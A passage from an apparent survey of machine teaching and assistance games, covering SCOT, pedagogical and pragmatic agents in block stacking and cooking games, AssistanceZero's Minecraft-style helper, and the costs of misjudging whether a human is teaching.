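Cakmak and Lopes also asked 80 people to teach these tasks online. The participants chose only the starting square, and a program drew the optimal path from it. Of the 40 who were simply asked for the most informative paths, five found an optimal set. The other 40 first read that a path teaches more when the alternatives near it are also good, and 17 of them found an optimal set. The learner's average uncertainty fell in all four tasks, but the improvement was statistically significant in only one. Like the participants in *Showing versus Doing*, these people had some sense of what a learner needs,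 but few came close to the best choice without help. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) hypothesizes that guidance derived from machine teaching improves people's teaching, and that the improvement carries over to another skill.

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in measuring a learner's uncertainty by the volume of reward weights still consistent with the demonstrations. Suppose two actions are equally good and the teacher demonstrates both. Each demonstration implies that the chosen action is at least as good as the other, so together they imply that the actions have exactly the same value. The weights that satisfy this condition form a flat slice of the weight space, which has no volume. The method therefore stops as though the learner had no uncertainty left, although the slice may still contain many different goals.

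In Brown and Niekum's alternative, the learner only has to find weights that lead to the same behaviour as the teacher's, not the exact weights. They call the set of all such weights the behavioural equivalence class of the teacher's policy. In their example, a grid of six cells has an exit in the upper left corner and a grey cell on the shortest path there from the upper right. The optimal policy avoids the grey cell even from the upper right corner. A demonstration that starts elsewhere can leave open the possibility that grey and white cells are equally bad. One that starts in the upper right corner and takes the longer path narrows the weights exactly as much as seeing the whole policy would.

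Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), lists the inequalities that define this class and removes those that follow from the others. It then works out which of the remaining inequalities each possible demonstration would establish, and repeatedly picks the demonstration that adds the most new ones until all are established.

On 20 random grids of 81 cells, the older volume method, using ten million random samples, took almost three hours and chose 8.5 state-action pairs on average. These were too few, and the learner it taught chose wrong actions in 19 percent of states. SCOT chose 17 pairs in about a second, and its learner was wrong in 0.7 percent of states. Because the teacher knows the goal, the size of SCOT's set is also a rough lower limit on how many demonstrations a learner would have to request if it chose them itself.

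Brown and Niekum also built a learner that assumes this kind of teacher. It multiplies the usual likelihood of the demonstrations under a reward function R by exp(−λ × gap). The gap is the difference between how informative the demonstrations are about R and how informative SCOT's best set of the same size would be. A candidate goal therefore loses probability if a good teacher would have chosen more informative demonstrations for it, as "left only" did in the line game. With λ = 0, the method is ordinary Bayesian IRL. In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, the new learner needed fewer demonstrations than the ordinary one, but SCOT had chosen the demonstrations, so the new learner's assumption about the teacher was correct.

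SCOT, like most work of this kind, teaches in one fixed environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that even unlimited feedback from one environment can fail to rule out rival reward functions. The paper's successor to SCOT first picks environments that expose different inequalities, then picks the feedback to give in each. This feedback can be a demonstration, a comparison of two paths, a correction or an emergency stop. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards the most, since one demonstration establishes many inequalities at once. Comparisons narrowed them the most when feedback was unlimited, because they can rank any two paths, including ones no sensible teacher would take. In environments not used for teaching, the method led to lower regret than spreading the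 same amount of feedback evenly.

### Two programs and a bucket of balls

SCOT needs a complete list of the inequalities behind the teacher's behaviour. A group at Sorbonne University instead trained a teacher by trial and error to act in ways that reveal its goal. They began with a small game in which both teacher and learner are programs, described in Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud (2022), *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions*.

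An agent draws two balls from a bucket of purple, orange and pink ones. Drawing orange then orange, or pink then orange, achieves only goal 1. Drawing orange then pink achieves both goal 1 and goal 2. Any other pair achieves neither. A teacher can therefore demonstrate goal 1 in three ways, but one of them, orange then pink, is also the only way to demonstrate goal 2.

The pedagogical teacher learned to show goal 1 by drawing pink and then orange. It avoided orange then pink, which is ambiguous, and orange then orange, which is ambiguous until the second draw. In this first version, the pragmatic learner learned from what the teacher left out. Purple balls were the most common, so if the teacher's draws looked unlikely for someone drawing at random five times in a row, the learner concluded that purple balls were useless for both goals.

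The main study, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, replaced that rule with a more general mechanism. Each agent has a policy π(a | s, g), which gives the probability of action a in state s when pursuing goal g. To infer the goal of a demonstration, an agent asks how likely it would have been to act that way itself:

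P(g | d) ∝ P(g) × π(a₁ | s₁, g) × π(a₂ | s₂, g) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ, g).

This is the same update as in Bayesian IRL, except that the learner's own policy takes the place of a model of the teacher.

The second ingredient is a bonus reward during training. After an agent reaches its goal, it applies the formula to its own actions and receives a bonus of 1 if the most probable goal is the one it was pursuing. Suppose an agent in the ball game draws pink then orange half the time and orange then pink the other half when pursuing goal 1, and always draws orange then pink for goal 2. When it sees orange then pink, the products are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for goal 1 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for goal 2, so it infers goal 2 with probability 2/3. If it was pursuing goal 1, it gets no bonus. Over many trials, the bonus shifts its policy for goal 1 towards pink then orange. Once it always draws in that order for goal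 1, it infers goal 2 from orange then pink with certainty. The agent uses the same policy to interpret others' actions, so the bonus also changes how it interprets them.

In the ball game, the teacher trained without the bonus could infer its own goal 82 percent of the time, and the pedagogical teacher 100 percent.

### Stacking blocks

The larger test uses two simulated robot arms and three coloured blocks. A goal specifies which blocks are close together and which are on top of which. Thirty-five combinations are physically possible, including stacks and pyramids.

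Suppose the red and green blocks are next to each other, the blue one is farther away, and the goal is to have blue next to red. A literal teacher ("naive" in the paper) moves blue over to red. All three blocks are now together, so the demonstration also fits the goal of bringing all three together. The literal teacher has no reason to avoid this ambiguity, because the reward depends only on the required blocks being close, and an extra block nearby doesn't reduce it. The pedagogical teacher moves red to blue, leaving green behind. When the goal is to have all three together, it places blue beside the other two. When Caselles-Dupré and colleagues ran this example, the literal teacher gave the same demonstration for both goals, and the pedagogical teacher gave a different one for each.

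Training has two phases. In the first, the teacher practises alone by reinforcement learning until it can reach all the goals. The pedagogical teacher also gets the bonus for inferring its own goal. In the second phase, the learner trains by repeating these steps:

1. The teacher picks a goal at random from those the learner has already reached at least once, and demonstrates it.
2. The learner infers the goal with its own policy.
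3. The teacher tells the learner whether the guess is correct. If it is, the learner stores the demonstration and trains on it.
4. The learner tries to reach the goal it guessed, and trains on that attempt too.

A literal learner does only this. A pragmatic learner also gets the bonus when it reaches the guessed goal and can infer that goal from its own actions. It gets the bonus in the same way whichever teacher it has, and it does not account for a teacher that is trying to be informative, so "pragmatic" does not have its usual meaning here.

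The first phase worked as intended. The pedagogical teacher could infer its own goal from 95.6 percent of its demonstrations, compared with 83.4 percent for the literal teacher. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues then drew 500 cases from a list they had compiled by hand, which paired each starting position with two easily confused goals. They counted a case as ambiguous if the teacher's demonstrations for the two goals achieved the same result. The literal teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous in 64 percent of cases and the pedagogical teacher's in 9 percent. Because the list contained only easily confused goals, the 64 percent is not the rate for block stacking in general.

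The next table gives the results of the second phase, averaged over five training runs. "Inferred" is the share of 1,750 test demonstrations for which the learner identified the goal, and "reached" is the share of attempts in which it achieved a goal it was given.

| Teacher and learner | Inferred, 100 demonstrations per goal | Reached, 100 per goal | Inferred, 1,000 per goal | Reached, 1,000 per goal |
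|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal, literal | 30.9% | 50.2% | 75.3% | 93.3% |
| Literal, pragmatic | 61.3% | 84.8% | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Pedagogical, literal | 49.6% | 62.7% | 80.0% | 94.5% |
| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 69.2% | 89.4% | 84.7% | 97.1% |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, the two bonuses together more than doubled correct inferences. The literal pair needed about 500 per goal to do as well (68.9 percent of goals inferred and 90.6 percent reached), so adding the bonuses helped about as much as giving five times as many demonstrations. With 1,000 per goal, the difference in goals reached shrank to less than four percentage points. Even 100 per goal adds up to 3,500 demonstrations across the 35 goals, far more than most people would give a robot. With ten per goal, no pair mastered all the goals, though the pedagogical teacher with the pragmatic learner still did best.

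With 100 demonstrations per goal, most of the improvement came from the learner. The pragmatic learner doubled its correct inferences even with a literal teacher, whose demonstrations were no less ambiguous. The bonus may make the learner's policies for different goals more distinct, so a demonstration fits one of them noticeably better. Alternatively, extra reward for successful attempts may speed up learning in general, and a more competent learner recognizes more of what it sees. The study didn't include a learner that gets the same bonus for every success, whatever it infers, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the pragmatic learner gained less than one point with the literal teacher, and the pedagogical teacher made more of a difference.

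Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also compared the learner with a separate neural network trained only to predict goals from demonstrations. With 100 pedagogical demonstrations per goal, the network identified 46.2 percent of goals, while the learner's own policy identified 69.2 percent. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, their accuracy was nearly equal. The researchers note that their method would be hard to apply to an infinite set of goals because it computes a probability for each one.

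The set-up makes the learner's job easier than it would be with a human teacher. Teacher and learner share a list of 35 goals, so the true goal is always among the candidates. The teacher confirms every correct guess, and the learner discards the demonstration after every wrong one, so it never trains on a demonstration labelled with the wrong goal. A human teacher would have to answer thousands of times, and a learner without those answers could train on its own wrong guesses. The learner didn't get these answers on the test demonstrations, and even the best teacher-learner pair got 31 percent of them wrong after 100 demonstrations per goal.

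The agents also don't model each other. The teacher checks whether it could infer the goal from its own demonstration and takes this as a sign that the learner could too. This is reasonable here because the two agents have the same kind of body, the same network design and much the same training, none of which a person and a robot share. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues left modelling the other agent to future work.

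### A teacher with an outdated picture of the learner

Two studies from 2026 add such models. In Lazarski and Fisac's study, the teacher anticipates how the learner will respond. They say that an action has "pedagogic leverage" towards a goal if it is a best choice under that goal and strictly worse than the best choice under every other goal. When a nearly error-free teacher takes such an action, the learner becomes almost certain of the goal. This happens even in a two-goal version of Tetris where the same action would leave an ordinary IRL learner in doubt.

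In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) examine what happens when the teacher's model of the learner is wrong. The teacher shows the learner pairs of behaviours and marks the better one in each. If the learner instead picks the pair and asks which is better, it gains at most one bit on average, because it must allow for either answer. A teacher that already knows the answer can pick a pair that rules out three quarters of the remaining possibilities, which gives the learner two bits. In simulation, a teacher that knew exactly what the learner believed needed about half as many rounds as a learner choosing its own questions.

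Much of that advantage depends on the teacher's knowledge being up to date. Mirenzi and Admoni give the example of a family teaching a household robot to set the table. One person teaches it where the utensils go on Monday, another corrects the position of the mug on Thursday, and then the first teaches it where the mug goes again. In simulations where four teachers took turns without knowing what the others had taught, part of the advantage disappeared.

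Mirenzi and Admoni's remedy is for the learner to show the teacher a pair of its own, as a statement of what it has already understood. The simplest version summarizes the learner's average belief. A more elaborate version tracks what the teacher probably thinks the learner knows and picks the true statement that best corrects that impression. In simulation, these corrective statements recovered more of the lost advantage than the summaries did. Mirenzi and Admoni then had 101 people take turns teaching with a simulated partner. The learner got closest to the true reward with the corrective statements. But when they counted only the regret that people removed in their own rounds, corrective statements did better than no statements, but not better than the simple summary.

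## The cooking game, in which teacher and learner reason about each other

In most of the teaching studies above, the teacher finishes a demonstration before the learner acts. When the two work on a task together, the learner has to start helping before it knows the goal. Two studies use cooking as an example of this. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, worked out how the teacher and learner should each act when they anticipate each other. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to compute those actions. Programs play both roles in all but one small trial.

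### Ingredients, recipes and moves

The kitchen in Fisac and colleagues' game has spinach, tomatoes and bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toast but no spinach, while salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toast. The teacher and learner can both chop and slice, but only the learner can purée or toast, so the teacher can't make either dish alone. The pair earns a reward only for the dish the teacher wants, and the teacher can't tell the learner which one it is.

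In Malik and colleagues' version, a sandwich takes two portions of bread and one of meat. Tomato soup takes one portion of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. In each round, the learner and the teacher each prepare one portion of an ingredient or do nothing. The right dish earns 1 and anything else earns 0.

### What a portion of bread can mean

Suppose the pair has two rounds and the learner moves first in each. The learner starts with meat, which both dishes need. The teacher wants a sandwich, but the learner gives soup a probability of 0.75. The teacher then makes bread.

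A literal learner might assume the teacher picks at random among the ingredients the dish still lacks. A teacher making a sandwich would then have to add bread, while a teacher making soup would add bread half the time and tomatoes the other half.

- Sandwich: 0.25 × 1 = 0.25
- Soup: 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375

After rescaling, the learner's belief is 0.4 for the sandwich and 0.6 for soup. It makes tomatoes, which ruins the sandwich.

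A pragmatic learner expects a teacher who wants soup to start with tomatoes, since no sandwich contains them. When the teacher starts with bread, the learner infers that the goal is a sandwich and adds the second portion, which completes the dish. The teacher made the same move in both cases, and it identified the recipe only because the pragmatic learner expected the teacher's choice to signal the goal.

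Assuming a more reliable teacher would not have helped the literal learner. Lazarski and Fisac derive a ceiling on what such a learner can conclude from one action. Suppose the action is one of k equally good actions under the true goal and one of m under a single rival goal. If the learner starts with belief b in the true goal, then even if it assumes a perfect teacher, its belief rises only to

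m b / (m b + k (1 − b)).

Here k is 1 and m is 2, so the ceiling is 2b / (1 + b), which is 0.4 when b is 0.25 and stays below one half whenever b is below 1/3. Lazarski and Fisac get the same formula for a literal robot in their two-goal version of Tetris, though a pragmatic robot has no such ceiling. If the literal robot's initial belief in the person's shape is below 1/3, it completes the other shape whichever of the two sensible moves the person makes.

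In both cooking studies, the teacher sometimes signals by doing nothing. Fisac and colleagues describe an episode in which the learner at first believes the teacher wants salad. On the second turn the teacher, who wants soup, waits instead of adding spinach. A pedagogical teacher who wanted salad would have added it, so the pragmatic learner switches to soup. The literal learner assumes the teacher acts as if the learner already knew the recipe, and it fails to infer soup from the same moves.

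In Malik and colleagues' solution for the sandwich and the soup, the teacher prepares tomatoes if it wants soup and pauses if it wants a sandwich, even though a pause would only waste a turn for someone cooking alone.

### An equilibrium between acting and interpreting

Fisac and colleagues start from the noisy-expert formula but let the value of an action depend on what the learner believes:

P(a | s, b, a^R; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a, a^R; θ)).

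Here b is the learner's belief and a^R is its current move, which the teacher sees before choosing a. Q is the total reward the pair can expect if the goal is θ and the teacher takes action a, including the effect of a on the learner's later help. The learner updates by Bayes' rule with this formula as the likelihood,

b′(θ) ∝ P(a | s, b, a^R; θ) × b(θ),

and then chooses the move with the highest expected Q.

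The two formulas depend on each other because the value of a signal depends on how the learner will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on which signals the teacher finds valuable. A pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium is a solution in which the teacher's values and the learner's interpretations agree. Fisac and colleagues compute it by working backwards from the end of the task, looking for agreement at each step.

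In the sandwich example, the two sides agree only if the teacher chooses the right signal reliably enough. Suppose the teacher considers only bread and tomatoes and makes no later mistakes, and the learner responds to bread by completing a sandwich and to tomatoes by completing soup. The right signal is then worth 1 to the teacher and the wrong one 0. At β = 5, the teacher sends the right signal with probability 0.993. If the learner starts with a belief of 0.25 in the sandwich, seeing bread raises it to 0.98, so completing the sandwich is its best response and the two sides agree. At β = 1, the teacher sends the right signal with probability 0.73, and bread raises the learner's belief to 0.48. Completing soup is then its best response, so the two sides no longer agree.

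Fisac and colleagues adapted this idea from Shafto and colleagues' account of teaching by examples, but the teacher in the cooking game cares about the meal, not about what the learner believes.

Like the office-supplies game, the cooking game can have more than one equilibrium. The task rules out some codes, though, because using tomatoes to signal a sandwich would spoil the sandwich. Fisac and colleagues point out that the equations leave the choice of equilibrium open, while people tend to follow habits. For example, someone who requests an object by pressing a blue or a red button will tend to settle on the button that matches the object's colour.

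Fisac and colleagues measured the benefit using four recipes, which the learner initially considered equally likely. They compared the equilibrium with standard IRL, in which the teacher ignores what the learner infers. The table shows how often each pair cooked the right dish.

| Simulated teacher | Standard IRL | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
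| Error-free | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1, neither pair does much better than picking one of the four recipes at random. At β = 2.5, the equilibrium pair does about as well as the IRL pair with an error-free teacher. The teacher and the learner both behave differently in the two columns, so the comparison doesn't show which of them contributes more.

### Why the teacher's knowledge shortens the search

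At each step, the imaginary coordinator in the 2016 method chooses a move for the learner and a rule that gives the teacher a move for each possible recipe. With three ingredients, each cook has four possible moves, counting the pause. With four recipes, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible rules for the teacher, which combine with the learner's four moves to make 1,024 joint choices. Each additional recipe multiplies that number by four.

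Malik and colleagues avoid searching through the rules by using the fact that the teacher knows everything, including the recipe. Their method works as follows:

1. Start at the end of the task and list plans for the learner. A plan gives the learner's next move and a follow-up plan for each move the teacher might make in response.
2. For every plan, store the reward it would earn in each state of the kitchen under each recipe.
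3. To evaluate a longer plan, take one recipe at a time. The plan already fixes how the learner will respond to each of the teacher's moves, so look up the stored reward for each one and assume that the teacher picks the best.
4. Store the result, discard plans that cannot be best under any belief, and go back one more round.

Step 3 is the modified Bellman update. (A Bellman update calculates the value of acting now from the values of the situations that could follow.) In symbols,

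α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ max over a^H of Σ T(s, a^H, a^R, s′) α_v(a^H)(s′),

where the sum is over next states s′. The state s includes the recipe, σ is the plan, a^R is its first move, v(a^H) is its follow-up to the teacher's move a^H, and α is the stored reward.

When the learner's plan is "make meat, then copy the teacher's ingredient", bread leads to a reward if the recipe is a sandwich but tomatoes don't, and the reverse is true for soup. The planner can therefore find the teacher's best move for each recipe separately, without testing every combination of recipes and moves. It could not do this if the teacher were also unsure of the goal, because the teacher would then need a single move that suited several recipes.

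The planner now chooses only among the learner's four moves. This cuts the time and memory for each step by a factor of |A^H|^|Θ|, the number of possible rules, and Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal. The method also works for teachers who make mistakes, as long as the probabilities of their moves depend on the moves' values. The planner then averages over the teacher's moves, weighted by probability, instead of taking the maximum.

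With two ingredients, the old and new exact methods took the following times.

| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the new method is about 3,500 times faster than the standard one. Adding ingredients makes the game harder to solve than adding recipes does, because a plan needs a response to every move the teacher could make. In a separate comparison with three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds. For larger kitchens, Malik and colleagues built the update into two approximate planners. One of them solved games with up to seven ingredients within an hour, while the standard version of that planner failed at five. The largest game they solved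 had about 10¹⁰ states.

### Longer menus, and who should adapt

Once they could solve games of this size, Malik and colleagues fixed the number of ingredients at three, varied the number of recipes, and compared the game's solution with standard IRL. The pair that followed the game's solution always made the right dish, while the IRL pair failed up to half the time. The IRL teacher often chose an ingredient that several recipes shared, so the learner was still unsure which recipe to make when it had to act.

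In another experiment, with four recipes, Malik and colleagues separated the teacher's contribution from the learner's by pairing each of four simulated teachers with learners trained to expect each of the four. Averaged over the learners, an error-free pedagogical teacher got the right dish 94 percent of the time and a noisy one 91 percent, compared with 70 percent for an error-free literal teacher and 41 percent for a noisy one. The learner's expectations mattered less, and a learner that expected an error-free literal teacher still succeeded every time with an error-free pedagogical one. So when the learner starts with an open mind, most of the gain comes from the teacher. In Fisac and colleagues' soup episode, where the learner starts with the wrong belief, the learner's interpretation decides the outcome.

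Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with a virtual robot in a two-round game with two to five recipes. With five recipes, people succeeded significantly more often with the pragmatic robot than with the literal one, but with fewer recipes the difference was not significant. Ten of the 12 preferred the pragmatic robot. However, the researchers had told participants which robot expected to be taught, and ten of the participants had technical backgrounds. Many said they had behaved similarly with both robots. One described choosing ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible." This suggests that some people teach even when they know the robot does not expect it.

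### From six recipes to 10^400 houses

A learner can search a list of recipes one by one, but most things people want help with don't come from a short list. In *AssistanceZero*, the goal is to build a house in a Minecraft-like world. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which can hold one of ten block types, including air. The teacher sees a blueprint of the house and the learner does not. Both can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, which gives over 20,000 possible actions. A correct placement or removal earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. The houses come from a collection that people had built, and the researchers kept some out of training for the tests.

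They first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that learns from rewards without planning ahead. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed or broke were wrong, so the learner learned to build almost nothing. The best of many PPO variants built 7 percent of the house.

AssistanceZero, the algorithm after which the paper is named, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. A search of this kind needs to know what each move will earn and what will happen next. Here both depend on the hidden house, so the network has to predict them. From the history of play, it produces four outputs:

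- a probability for each of the learner's possible actions;
- an estimate of the total reward still to come;
- a probability for each block type at each position in the finished house;
- a probability for each action the teacher might take next.

The search tries an action for the learner, samples a response from the predicted teacher, and averages the reward over the predicted houses. It then continues from the new situation, and after many trials it favours the actions that led to the most reward. Training brings the network's action probabilities closer to the search's choices and checks its other predictions against what happened. With the same simulated teacher as in the PPO tests, the learner built 27 percent of the house, and the teacher needed 158 placements and removals instead of 200. After training, the network did equally well without the search.

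Unlike the modified Bellman update, AssistanceZero has no proof that it finds the best policy. The guarantees proved by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues don't cover it either, because they apply only to games where each side makes one move per round.

### A teacher copied from five people

AssistanceZero also does without the equilibrium. It trains the learner to respond as well as possible to a fixed model of the teacher. That model doesn't adjust its moves to the new learner, so any teaching must already be built into it.

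The researchers tested several models against data from five people, who played 18 building sessions. In half the sessions, an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. Models trained only to maximize reward predicted people's actions poorly and built far faster than people did, finishing about 96 percent of a house in five minutes, compared with 42 percent for people. A model that imitated the recorded actions predicted them well but built only 17 percent in that time. The best compromise was piKL, which runs a search but favours actions that the imitation model considers likely. It built 44 percent in five minutes and still predicted people's actions fairly well. Learners trained with piKL teachers also worked best with the other simulated teachers, and those trained with purely reward-maximizing teachers worked worst.

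The researchers used a piKL teacher to compare AssistanceZero with two other ways of training the learner. The "pretrained" learner predicted a builder's next action without seeing the blueprint, much like software that autocompletes code. The "fine-tuned" learner was the pretrained one trained further to imitate the experienced helper.

| Learner | House completed | Teacher's placements and removals | Share built by learner |
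|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The researchers then tested the learner with 16 people. After a practice round, each participant built the same house four times in random order: alone, with the fine-tuned learner, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They did not know which helper they had. On a five-point helpfulness scale, they rated the fine-tuned learner 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer placements and removals with AssistanceZero than alone. A model built from five people's play was therefore good enough to train a learner that helped these participants.

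### Correction without questions

The AssistanceZero learner could not ask questions because the game has no way to send messages. It could only infer the intended house from what people built and how they corrected its work. In one session described on the *AssistanceZero* project page, the learner built the walls one block too tall. When the participant broke one of the extra blocks, the learner treated that single correction as evidence about the whole wall and helped remove the rest.

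Learning this way works well when mistakes are easy to undo, as they are with Minecraft blocks. It is still difficult for the helper to know when to act. *MindZero* (2026), which trains a helper for a simpler building task, points out that a helper has little left to contribute if it waits too long, and can lose a lot by working towards the wrong goal if it commits too early.

*AssistanceZero* leaves asking questions to future work. It proposes an assistance game for language models in which chat messages are the actions, one model plays a user with a hidden task, and another judges whether the task was completed. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a similar game in 2026, but they consider neither Malik and colleagues' solution method nor that of *AssistanceZero* suitable for goals and actions expressed in ordinary language. Their assistant uses a language model to propose a few possible intentions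 and weighs them against the conversation. It then simulates the user's likely replies to compare asking now with acting and being corrected.

They tested this on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. In one version, the assistant's first answer was final, and in the other, the user could correct it. In a comparison using a small language model, their assistant asked fewer questions when corrections were possible, and the total number of questions and corrections fell too. Both numbers rose with every other method they tested.

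## Walking on the grass and the cost of misjudging the teacher

A pragmatic learner draws strong conclusions from small signs, which helps only if the teacher meant them as signs. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) examined what happens when the learner misjudges the teacher's intent.

In one example, a robot watches a person walk across a park. It knows that the pavement is always allowed and has to work out whether the grass is too. If the grass is forbidden, everyone keeps to the pavement. If it is allowed, a literal teacher has no preference and walks on the grass half the time, while a pedagogical teacher always walks on it to show the robot that it is allowed.

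Suppose the robot starts from even odds and sees the person keep to the pavement. A literal learner calculates:

- Grass allowed: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- Grass forbidden: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

After rescaling, it gives "allowed" a probability of 1/3. A pragmatic learner (the "pedagogic robot" in the paper) reasons that a teacher who was free to use the grass would have used it. The first product becomes 0.5 × 0, so this learner's belief in "allowed" drops to 0.

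If the teacher was pedagogical, the correct probability is 0, and the literal learner is just less sure than it could be. But if the teacher was literal, the correct probability is 1/3, and the pragmatic learner is certain of something that is false one time in three.

That certainty also removes any reason to ask. Suppose the robot earns 10 points by crossing the grass when it is allowed, loses 10 when it is forbidden, and gets 0 for using the pavement. If it puts the chance that crossing is allowed at 1/3, it should use the pavement, and a truthful answer would raise its expected score by 1/3 × 10, or about 3.3 points. If it puts the chance at 0, it expects to gain nothing from an answer.

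Watching more walks doesn't help a pragmatic learner whose teacher is literal. Suppose the learner allows for a 1 percent chance that the teacher slips. Each walk on the grass then multiplies the odds of "allowed" by 99, and each walk on the pavement divides them by 99. A literal teacher on permitted grass does both equally often, so the odds never settle. After any odd number of walks, the learner is at least 99 percent sure of one answer, and half the time that answer is wrong. A literal learner with the same allowance multiplies the odds by 50 after a grass walk but only halves them after a pavement walk, so it soon concludes correctly that walking on the grass is allowed.

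### Ranking the four pairings

The robot can now ask before it crosses, for a penalty of 1 point. The literal learner asks whenever it has seen the person use the pavement, while the pragmatic learner never asks. If walking on the grass is allowed half the time, the pairs earn the following on average.

| Teacher | Learner | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical | Pragmatic | 5 |
| Pedagogical | Literal | 4.5 |
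| Literal | Literal | 4.25 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 2.5 |

Milli and Dragan prove that no pair in this list can do better than the pair above it, in any game where teacher and learner share one payoff. Write U(H, R) for the payoff of teacher H with learner R. H₀ is the literal teacher, and the literal learner R₀ is a best response to it, meaning that no other learner does better with H₀. The pedagogical teacher H₁ is an "improving response" to R₀, meaning that it does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does. The pragmatic learner R₁ is a best response to H₁. Then

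U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. R₁ is a best response to H₁, so R₀ can't do better with that teacher.
2. H₁ is an improving response to R₀, so it does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does.
3. R₀ is a best response to H₀, so R₁ can't do better with that teacher.

The two mismatched pairs rank second and last, so a learner that mistakes a literal teacher for a pedagogical one never does better than a learner that makes the opposite mistake. This holds whether the payoff is reward or the accuracy of the learner's inference. It also holds however irrational the teacher is, provided that its attempt to teach doesn't make things worse. The condition on the learner is stricter, because it must give a best response to the teacher it was designed for, which requires an exactly correct model of that teacher.

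The block-stacking results of Caselles-Dupré and colleagues don't necessarily contradict the ranking, even though their pragmatic learner did better with a literal teacher than their literal learner did with a pedagogical one. Neither learner was a best response to a teacher, and the pragmatic one simply got a bonus for recognizing its own goals.

The theorem only partly settles which learner a designer should choose, because it compares pairs with different teachers, and the designer of a household robot can't choose the teacher. It does show that the literal learner has the better worst case (4.25 points against 2.5 on the grass), but which learner does better on average depends on how common each kind of teacher is. On the grass, a pragmatic learner scores 0.5 points more than a literal learner with a pedagogical teacher and 1.75 points less with a literal one, so it is the better choice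 only if more than about 78 percent of teachers are pedagogical. In another game, the gain could be larger than the loss.

### The same question with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then used demonstrations from real people in Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment. Some of the 60 participants just did the task, while others tried to teach a learner which of eight possible reward functions applied.

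Two programs took that learner's place. Both began by assigning equal probability to all eight reward functions, updated by Bayes' rule and guessed the most probable one. The literal learner assumed the teacher was a noisy expert, while the pragmatic learner assumed the teacher valued both the points on the grid and each increase in a literal learner's belief in the true reward function. The pragmatic learner's settings came from a follow-up study that had fitted them to these same demonstrations, so if anything the test favoured it.

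As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic learner was significantly less accurate with people who were just doing the task than the literal learner was with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the pragmatic learner also did slightly worse than the literal one when both learned from people who were trying to teach. That difference wasn't statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that assuming that people were teaching brought no benefit. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers that followed the pedagogical model exactly, the pragmatic learner was more accurate than the literal one, as expected.

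Their first explanation is that people vary. The literal model better fit 89.7 percent of those who were only doing the task, but the pedagogical model better fit only 70.0 percent of those asked to teach. The other 30 percent apparently just walked to the exit. In a simulation where only 70 percent of teachers were pedagogical, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell by about ten points, to 90 percent, while the literal learner's barely changed.

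In another model, each person mixes the two styles from step to step. A half-and-half mixture predicted the teaching group's behaviour far better than either pure model. So did a mixture with just 1 percent of one style, which suggests that the pure models assign almost no probability to some of what people did.

Variation of this kind can't fully explain why the literal learner did better, because a pragmatic learner at 90 percent would still have beaten it. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the pedagogical model in ways nobody has identified, and that the literal learner performs better under those departures too. The data are limited because the participants believed they were teaching a person, and people may teach a robot differently.

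### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to fix the pragmatic learner by giving it the mixture model, which predicts people better, but the learner's performance did not improve. They then constructed a small example to show how a model can predict behaviour better but infer goals worse.

A teacher has goal A or goal B and can do x, y or z. In nine demonstrations, goal A led to x twice and y once, and goal B led to y twice and z four times. Model 1 matches these frequencies exactly. Model 2 is the same for goal A but swaps the frequencies for goal B, with y two thirds of the time and z one third. The nine demonstrations are four times as probable under model 1 as under model 2.

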